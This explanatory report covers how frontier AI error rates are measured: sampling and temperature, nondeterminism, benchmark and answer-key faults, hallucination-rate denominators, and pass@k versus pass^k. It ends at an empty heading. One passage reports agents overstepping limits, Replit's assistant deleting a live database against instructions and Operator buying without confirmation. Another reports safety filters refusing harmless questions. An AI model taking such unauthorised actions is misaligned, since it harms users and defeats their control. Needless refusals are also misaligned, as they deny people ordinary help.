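# The reliability of frontier AI models: error rates, whether a flawless model is possible, and where models outperform experts

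## Errors, runs and benchmarks

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, now prove major theorems in mathematics but still fail some questions that most people answer in about a minute. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, many about photographs, and every model got some wrong.

The usual measure of such failures is the error rate, which is the share of runs that a grader judges wrong, given a stated set of tasks and grading method. A run is one attempt by a model at one task. The rate is based on runs rather than questions because the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

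### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, based on all the text so far. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

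Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is a setting called the temperature.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example with only four candidate tokens. A customer wants a refund, and the model can look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. These options have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 respectively. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the scores are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to about 19.125. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probabilities in the middle row of the table.

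| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The software then samples a token by drawing a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 selects the lookup, a number from 0.637 to 0.839 selects escalation, and so on. As a result, about one run in fifty denies the refund outright, and two runs start with different tokens slightly more than half the time. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the top token, and a higher one spreads it out.

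The chosen token is added to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different draw can change the rest of the answer. In an agent, a system in which a model calls tools and acts on the results in a loop, a different draw may lead to a different action. Agent runs also vary for reasons unrelated to sampling, such as a web page changing between runs or a database timing out.

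### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

Softmax divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at zero. At that setting, software usually picks the highest-scoring token every time. This removes the random draw, so identical prompts should give identical answers.

In practice, models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In a test described in its 2025 report *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

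The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, so other people's traffic changes the last digits of the scores. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the same batch gives the same result every time, but a customer cannot see or control the batch. It therefore considers the common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, mostly wrong for language models.

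A change in the last digits matters only where two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs that diverge at such a point. In one run, "know" leads "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%; in the other, "have" leads by 46.65% to 46.64%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds the same pattern across several models and chips, with a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, still favors temperature zero because the remaining variation is confined to the few items where two options are almost equally likely.

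For models that reason at length before answering, those few items can noticeably change a score. Yuan and colleagues always had the model choose the most likely token and varied only the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size, in 12 combinations. A small reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed the variation on the competition.

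Engineers can also fix the order of the additions. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a worse slowdown, in which a single request for repeatable output slowed a whole batch and cut throughput by 56%. The production versions also don't fully work yet. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. Three of four configurations reproduced every score exactly with one small model, but all four showed mismatches with another. Their own engine matched in all 5,488 comparisons, though it runs slower than either program's default mode. Some customers cannot request temperature zero at all, because a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets the temperature can return an error,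 according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

Repeatability would make errors easier to study but not less frequent, since a perfectly repeatable model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Benchmarks, answer keys and graders

Counting errors requires fixed tasks and a definition of a right answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes it as "a curated selection of questions and answers". The stored correct answers are the answer key. The grader judges a model's output by comparing it with the key or another standard.

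Some graders are simple programs. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a benchmark that checks whether a response has the required number of capital letters or ends with a given phrase. If the task is to write a joke about funerals in Azeri, a language detector can check that the text is in Azeri but not that it is a joke. For code, the grader is often a set of tests that the program must pass. When correct answers can take many forms, the grader is often another language model. Kelly and colleagues gave one the question, the response and the reference answer, and had it return yes or no.

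Graders and answer keys also contain mistakes. Kelly and colleagues had a second model audit the answers marked wrong, and it flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible. These made up roughly 0.3% of all runs, too few to meaningfully affect their results. Faulty keys can distort results far more. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, but had to drop 24 because an earlier audit had found wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions in them. The models' measured accuracy rose across the board on the remaining 26, which shows that part of the apparent model error came from the test.

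Error rates also depend on the choice of tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel had failed it in four tries, so error rates on their benchmark are a poor guide to performance on easy questions in general. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* criticizes researchers for mostly reporting scores as if they were the same thing as abilities. An error rate of 5% applies only to the model, tasks and grader used to measure it.

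### Kinds of failure

A single percentage also puts very different events together. The plainest is a wrong answer, such as a count that is off by one.

A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none expressed doubt. Hallucinations overlap with wrong answers, but a response can also reach the right conclusion while citing an invented source, and a grader that checks only the conclusion will pass it.

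Agents can take harmful actions. Rabanser and colleagues note that Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An agent can do something like this and still complete its task, so Rabanser and colleagues examined the full record of each run as well as its outcome.

An omission is harder to detect than a false statement, because every sentence in the text can still be true. If a model summarises a patient's file and leaves out a penicillin allergy, a grader that only checks whether each sentence is true will miss the error.

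An unneeded refusal is a failure to answer a harmless request. On the elementary questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, safety filters blocked Claude Opus 5.5 in 1.6% of runs. Kelly and colleagues counted these as failures because they thought models should not refuse such basic tasks. Across the 18 models, refusals made up 3% of failed runs and wrong answers 95%, but this split is specific to a quiz, where models cannot take harmful actions such as deleting a database.

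Errors within one category also differ in how much harm they do. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a model can do in at least some runs. Reliability is how dependably it does what it is capable of, across runs, wordings and conditions. For example, a model that finds a competition proof in three runs out of ten can do the proof, but not reliably. Another model might never find the proof but get a long division right every time, however the user phrases it. That model lacks the first one's capability but is fully reliable within its own range.

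Real models show the same split between occasional and consistent success. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four close variants and estimated the results of running each variant four times, for 16 runs per family. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a small and fast model, they estimated that at least one of the 16 runs would be right in 98.5% of families, but all 16 would be right in only 25.6%.

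Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent from run to run as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. They treat consistency as one part of reliability, alongside predictability, robustness to changed conditions, and limits on the harm that failures cause.

### Calibration and abstention

An unreliable model is more useful if it indicates when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and another 100 with 50% confidence. If 80 of the first group and 50 of the second are right, the model is perfectly calibrated, although it got 70 of its 200 answers wrong. If only 60 of the first group are right, it is overconfident on those answers by 20 percentage points.

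Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions to which a model gives a definite answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is two points higher for o4-mini because it counts an abstention as a failure, just like a wrong answer. But o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

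### Two questions about error

Whether a model can be free of error depends, in OpenAI's account, on what counts as an error. The company argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could determine, but that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The difficulty is working out how much a model could answer without ever being wrong, since a model that abstained on everything would make no false statements but would be useless.

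A model can outperform experts and still make errors, because people make errors too. A human baseline, the measured performance of people on a model's tasks, includes those errors. The volunteers and raters who answered the final questions of *Humanity's First Exam* got 50 of 544 answers wrong, even though the questions were chosen for being easy. A claim that a model outperforms experts needs both error rates, measured on the same tasks, and some account of the consequences of each side's mistakes.

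## How error rates are measured and where they stand

When OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026, it gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*). Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put the rate at 51%.

Both figures can be right, because a model has no single error rate. The rate depends on the tasks, the grader, the tools the model can use, and the set of questions the percentage is calculated from. OpenAI used an internal test about which it has published little. Artificial Analysis asked hard factual questions, gave the model no way to look anything up, and calculated its figure from only the questions the model failed to answer correctly.

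### Three denominators

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 57 correctly and 37 incorrectly, and abstains on 6. There are three reasonable ways to calculate an error rate from these results.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 37 / 100 | 37% |
| Questions attempted | 37 / 94 | 39% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 37 / 43 | 86% |

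The 37% is the chance that the model will give a false answer to a question of this kind. For someone who already has an answer from the model, the chance that it is wrong is 39%. The 86% measures the model's tendency to bluff, which is how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer when it fails to give a right one.

The "hallucination rate" of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, uses the last denominator. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They told the models to answer only when confident, and had another language model sort the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially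 correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies in the four groups, the two main scores are:

Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The worked example above is close to a real result. On an earlier version of its leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. The difference between those figures is the share of replies that were incorrect, about 37%. The other 6% were abstentions or partially correct answers. The hallucination rate is calculated only from the 43% of replies that were not fully correct, so it comes to about 86%, more than twice the share of all replies that were incorrect.

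This denominator also shrinks as a model learns more. A model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 1 abstention has a hallucination rate of 90%, although it gives a quarter as many false answers as the model in the example.

The ranking of two models can reverse when the denominator changes. In the 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while xAI's Grok 4 had 39% and 64%. That works out to wrong answers on about 22% of all questions for Haiku and about 39% for Grok 4. But among replies that were fully right or fully wrong, 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with 50% of Grok 4's. Haiku gave fewer false answers overall mostly because it answered less often.

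Plain accuracy rewards guessing. The net score partly avoids this problem by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. But Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

### Tasks, tools and settings

Changing the questions changes a model's error rate even if the model stays the same. For the original AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and tried them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original. Anyone who compared a model's September score with its November score could wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

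The software and tools around a model, called its harness, can matter more than the choice of model. The Arc Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. According to Forlini, the foundation found that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. Both scores are accurate, but the higher one measures the model together with a harness that a customer may not have.

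It isn't always clear which model produced the answers, either. When Claude Fable 5 declines a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer in its place. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index, and that Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in the score. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the substitute answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The scores that count refusals as failures are a better guide to Fable 5 alone, while those with substitute answers better show what a customer would get with the substitution switched on.

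Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that the reported rate of 4.2% fell to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% by the following day. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. This is a fair description, but noise of that size is as large as the rate OpenAI was reporting. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the model's technical documentation did not give the number of test items. Without that number, readers cannot work out how much of the change from 4.2% to 2% could be due to chance.

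### What a clean test can show

The number of test items matters most when a model makes no errors. A perfect score does not show that the error rate is zero, because a model that fails once in a thousand tasks will usually complete a hundred without a mistake.

A short calculation shows how high the true rate could still be. Let *p* be the true error rate, and suppose the model attempts *n* tasks drawn at random and independently from the kind of task in question. It succeeds at each with probability 1 − *p*, so it succeeds at all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean result would be. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the probability of a clean result falls to 5%:

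(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which leaves *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials, all without failure | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0998% |

Showing at this level of confidence that an error rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A thousand trials are too few, because a model with an error rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of completing them all without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. Since 3/*n* is above zero for every *n*, no finite test can show that the rate is zero.

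The "95%" describes how often the method gives a correct bound. If many testers used it on many models, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true error rate. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that a particular model's error rate is under its bound, because that chance also depends on what was known about the model beforehand.

### Why repeating the same prompts is not enough

Running 100 tasks 30 times each does not produce 3,000 independent trials. A tester might be tempted to do this because 3,000 different tasks are expensive to write and grade.

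Suppose a model always fails on 1% of the tasks users bring and never fails on the rest. A random selection of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of including none that the model fails. If that happens, all 3,000 runs (30 per task) succeed, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate, when the true rate is 1%. Running each task 300 times would lower the bound to 0.01%, even further from the true rate.

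The same thing happens when the model makes some errors. With *m* tasks and *k* runs of each, the uncertainty in the measured error rate is

standard error = √( *B*/*m* + *W*/(*m* × *k*) )

Here *B* is the variance in error rate between tasks, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term. For example, a model might have an error rate of 10% on 100 tasks with 30 runs each. If it always fails on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, the standard error is 3 percentage points, the same as with one run per task. If every run of every task instead has a 10% chance of failing, the standard error falls to about half a point. Real models are somewhere between these extremes.

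Repeated runs do show how consistently a model handles a given task, and they are used to estimate pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs succeed. Jackson and colleagues repeated their test ten times with a few models and found that the scores barely moved, so they publish results from a single pass. The small variation is good evidence that another pass over the same 6,000 questions would give nearly the same score, but much weaker evidence of how a model would score on new questions about other topics.

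A model can also fail different tasks for the same reason. If a tester asks the same question about ten US states, a model that misunderstands the question may get all ten wrong because of that one mistake. Ten correct answers to such questions are therefore weaker evidence of reliability than ten correct answers to unrelated questions.

### Faulty answer keys

These error rates are accurate only if the answers used for grading are correct. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) examined fifteen older benchmarks that many researchers had stopped using because models scored around 90% or 95% on them. It checked whether flaws in the benchmarks caused the remaining errors, as researchers commonly claimed.

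They gave each question to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. Some answer keys were wrong. One arithmetic question begins "You had 14 bags with equal number of cookies" and then asks how many bags of cookies there are, but the key gives 2. Other questions had no good answer. In one, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer then divides 40 new cows among "the twenty stalls". Another asks whether a baby in a photograph is wearing socks, but the photograph doesn't show whether it is.

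Vendrow and colleagues corrected wrong answer keys where they could and discarded the bad questions, by their counts 662 of 3,662, more than half of them from a single set about photographs. They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of 100% should be possible. For most of the fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faulty questions or answer keys. The method probably misses some faults, because nobody reviews a question if every model's answer matches a wrong key.

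The remaining failures were the models' own errors. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, none of the models tested, the leading ones as of January 2025, answered every question correctly. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models failed to work out that "it" was the coffee. Noise in the answer keys had hidden errors like this because developers had stopped looking at the last 5%.

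The cleaned sets contain exactly 3,000 questions in total. By the rule of three, a perfect score on all of them would only show that a model's error rate on that mix of questions is below about 0.1%. Each set alone is a much weaker test. The smallest has 100 questions, so a perfect score on it is compatible with an error rate of 3%.

If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that scores 95% may have a true accuracy anywhere from 90% to 100%. On a 100-question benchmark with five wrong keys, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95, because the grader rejects its correct answers to the five faulty questions. But a model can also score 95 with only 90 correct answers if it gets five of the sound questions wrong and agrees with all five wrong keys, perhaps because it saw the keys in training or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote them. A score of 100 would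 be a bad sign, since a model can get it only by giving five wrong answers. In general, if a share *e* of the keys is wrong, the true accuracy can be anywhere from *e* below the measured score to *e* above it, up to a limit of 100%.

Answer keys for agent benchmarks are harder to write because they have to specify what the agent should do as well as what it should say. A 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon led Rabanser and colleagues to drop 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. When almost half of a benchmark's tasks are suspect, readers can learn very little about a model from its error rate until someone has read the failed runs.

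*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench. A customer asks an agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306. The agent makes all the expected database changes and reports a total of $708. The grader fails it because the reply does not contain "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer asked to cancel.

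Other faults make models look better than they are. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench and found 24, all of them airline tasks, that an agent could pass by doing nothing. (The number is the same as in the Amazon audit, but the fault is different.) In these tasks the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, as it might when a customer asks for a refund that the rules don't allow, so an agent that does nothing also leaves it in the right state. *Veritas* also ran the reference solutions to the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and 22 failed the benchmark's own tests. Some of these failures may be due to differences in the computers used.

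Audits tend to find benchmark faults that lower models' scores and miss those that raise them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares four audits of the τ-bench airline tasks, two by people and two by language models. The language models had instructions to stop immediately if a run had not failed, so they could find good runs that the benchmark had rejected but not bad runs that it had accepted.

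### Error rates in 2026

AA-Omniscience provides the most recent figures for recall without tools. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the October 2026 version with an accuracy of 79% and a net score (correct minus wrong answers) of 67, according to Artificial Analysis. It therefore answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is about 57% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. This second share, the hallucination rate, is only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so that model answers at most about 4% of all questions wrongly. It achieves this by answering fewer questions. Its net score is at most 64, so its accuracy is at most about 65%.

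Which of the two models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score treats one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer, and Fable 5.2 scores higher on it. For someone checking drug doses, a wrong answer may outweigh many right ones, so Gemini's fewer wrong answers could matter more than Fable's additional right ones. The hallucination rate alone would be a poor basis for choosing, though, because LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

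Models do better when they are given the facts. The company Vectara has models summarize documents and uses a detector to flag summaries containing claims that the document doesn't support. The website CodingFleet, a secondhand source, lists May 2026 rates of 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. This kind of test does not penalize summaries for omitting important information. The two models ranked in the opposite order on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard at about the same time, where Opus 4.7 had a net score of 26, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 20.

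Questions about voting come closer to everyday use, since people ask them and chatbots can search for the answers. In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, asked six models with web search on 15 such questions about each of ten US states. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that 29% of the English responses were flawed. About 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were out of date and 6% were inaccurate. In two responses, Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day.

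The error rate for those 900 responses is 6%, 12% or 29%, depending on how strict the grader is. De la Fuente and colleagues say that 12% of the responses, those that were outdated or inaccurate, could meaningfully mislead a voter. But they define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, so there is good reason to take the 29% figure, which includes incomplete answers, seriously too.

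GPT-5.5 did best, with flaws in 11% of its English responses, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 16%. The other four models ranged from 34% for Grok 4.3 to 39% for Muse Spark, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 36%. Each model answered each of the 150 questions once, so chance could easily explain the eight-response gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not the larger gap between either of them and Sonnet. All six models did worse in Spanish, where the overall share of flawed responses rose from 29% to 45%.

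These rates are probably higher than a national average would be, because the researchers chose several of the states for their recent rule changes and lawsuits. They also tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the companies' own apps. OpenAI has since connected ChatGPT to Democracy Works, an organization that compiles voting rules with state and local officials, according to an October update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

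Such partnerships have not solved the problem. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, Washington Post, 2026) tested six chatbots on addresses in every US county and collected more than 3,000 guides. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. In 48% of cases the chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in. Many of the errors came from websites that the chatbots had found through search and cited, some of which appeared to be AI-written.

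The table gives the figures side by side, along with OpenAI's 2025 results on SimpleQA.

| Task | Model | Date | Error rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard facts, no tools (AA-Omniscience v1.1) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | About 12% | All questions |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | About 57% | Questions not answered correctly |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Late 2026 | 4% | Questions not answered correctly |
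| Hard facts, no tools (original AA-Omniscience) | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 51% | Questions not answered correctly |
| | GPT-5.5 | About May 2026 | 37% | All questions |
| Short facts (SimpleQA) | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 2025 | 26% | All questions |
| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 2025 | 54% | Questions attempted |
| OpenAI's internal hallucination test | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 4.2% | Not stated |
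| Summaries of supplied documents (Vectara) | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 9.3% | Summaries |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 12.0% | Summaries |
| Voting questions in English, with search | GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 11% | All responses; errors include incomplete answers |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | June 2026 | 16% | All responses; errors include incomplete answers |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June 2026 | 36% | All responses; errors include incomplete answers |

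Most of these rows can't be compared. The safest comparisons are between models on the same version of the same test with the same denominator. By that standard, at least one kind of error has fallen quickly. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Astra's accuracy was also four points higher than Sol's, so its lower hallucination rate did not come from declining questions that Sol could answer.

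## Why average accuracy does not measure reliability

An error rate is an average over tasks and runs, so very different patterns of failure can produce the same rate. Suppose two models each have an accuracy of 90% on a set of customer-service tasks. The first always fails the same 10% of the tasks and completes the rest, while the second has a 10% chance of failing any task on any run. If a tester runs each task once, both models score about 90%. If the tester runs each task eight times, the first model succeeds on all eight runs for 90% of the tasks, and the second for only about 43%.

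### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs of a task is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* runs are correct. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Pass@k is the probability that a model solves a task in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the probability that it solves the task in all k. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks. With one run, both scores equal accuracy. As k increases, pass@k rises or stays the same, while pass^k falls or stays the same.

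Researchers who evaluate code generation use pass@k because they can run tests to find one working program among many attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent usually gets one chance with each customer.

Testers don't know *p*, so they have to estimate both measures from *n* runs, of which *c* were correct. Yao and colleagues consider every group of *k* runs that a tester could pick from the *n*, and calculate the share of groups with at least one correct run, or with only correct runs. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the estimates for one task are:

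pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

For example, suppose a model gets a task right in 5 of 6 runs. Its estimated pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs. Since only one run failed, every group of four has at least one correct run, so pass@4 is 100%. In five of the 15 groups, all four runs are correct, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. The same six runs can be scored as 100%, 83% or 33%, depending on the metric.

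Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give (5/6)⁴, or 48%, instead of 33%. This "plug-in" estimate is too high on average. The group-based estimate is right on average, but it can be far off for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing agents, describes an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and puts the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience at 2.2%. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The table shows what the group-based method would estimate for an agent with that true success rate.

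| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this result | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the estimates average 16.8%, which is the correct value. The plug-in method would average about 29%. The 2.2% estimate is therefore noisy and meaningful only as part of an average over many tasks.

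*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) shows how much the two measures can differ for current models. It tested agents on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once, but only 18% all 20 times (its pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on accuracy, with 58%, but second on pass^20, with 47%, just behind Claude Opus 5. If every task had been equally hard for Astra, 58% accuracy would have given a pass^20 of about 0.002%, so most of its successes must come from tasks that it almost always completes.

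These pass^20 figures are somewhat high because they are plug-in estimates, which raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs therefore still counts as 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of a pass. GPT-5.2 completed 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) in all 20 runs, but its reported pass^20 is 11.75%.

The gap between accuracy and pass@k comes from problems that a model can solve but often doesn't. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes only the current model, and neither predicts nor limits the accuracy that more training could achieve.

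### Which pattern of failure is better

Someone who runs a single task once has no reason to prefer either the steady model or the erratic one, since each has a 90% chance of success.

Suppose a company has a model write the same ten reports every night. A steady model gets nine right and always gets the same one wrong. Once the staff notice, they can write that report themselves and leave the rest to the model. An erratic model also averages nine right, but it gets different reports wrong on different nights, so somebody has to check all ten. However, it gets all ten right on about 35% of nights, which the steady model never does.

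The erratic model is better for anyone who can easily and reliably recognise a correct result. Running it twice raises the chance of at least one success from 90% to 99%, while rerunning the steady model does not improve the chance of success.

The steady model's advantage depends on someone finding out which tasks it fails. If nobody does, the same customers get the wrong answer every time they ask.

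### Two benchmarks for repeated runs

τ-bench simulates the customer service of an online shop and an airline. One language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing a database. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones, and would settle for whichever saves more money if only one is possible. The run succeeds if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle and the agent's messages include the two amounts the customer asked about.

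The simulated customer's wording changes from run to run, so pass^k on τ-bench also measures how well the agent handles different conversations. Yao and colleagues ran the agents at temperature 0 and the customer at temperature 1. The best agent in 2024, based on GPT-4o, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, was below 25%.

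No one could have predicted that figure from accuracy alone. For an average accuracy *a*, pass^k can range from *a*ᵏ, if the model is equally likely to succeed at every task, to *a*, if it always succeeds at some tasks and always fails the others. For an accuracy of 61% and eight runs, the range is 2% to 61%.

GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. People typically answer more than 90% correctly. An agent can go almost anywhere on the web in GAIA but has only a small set of tools in τ-bench, so the two benchmarks test reliability under very different conditions.

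### The Princeton reliability study

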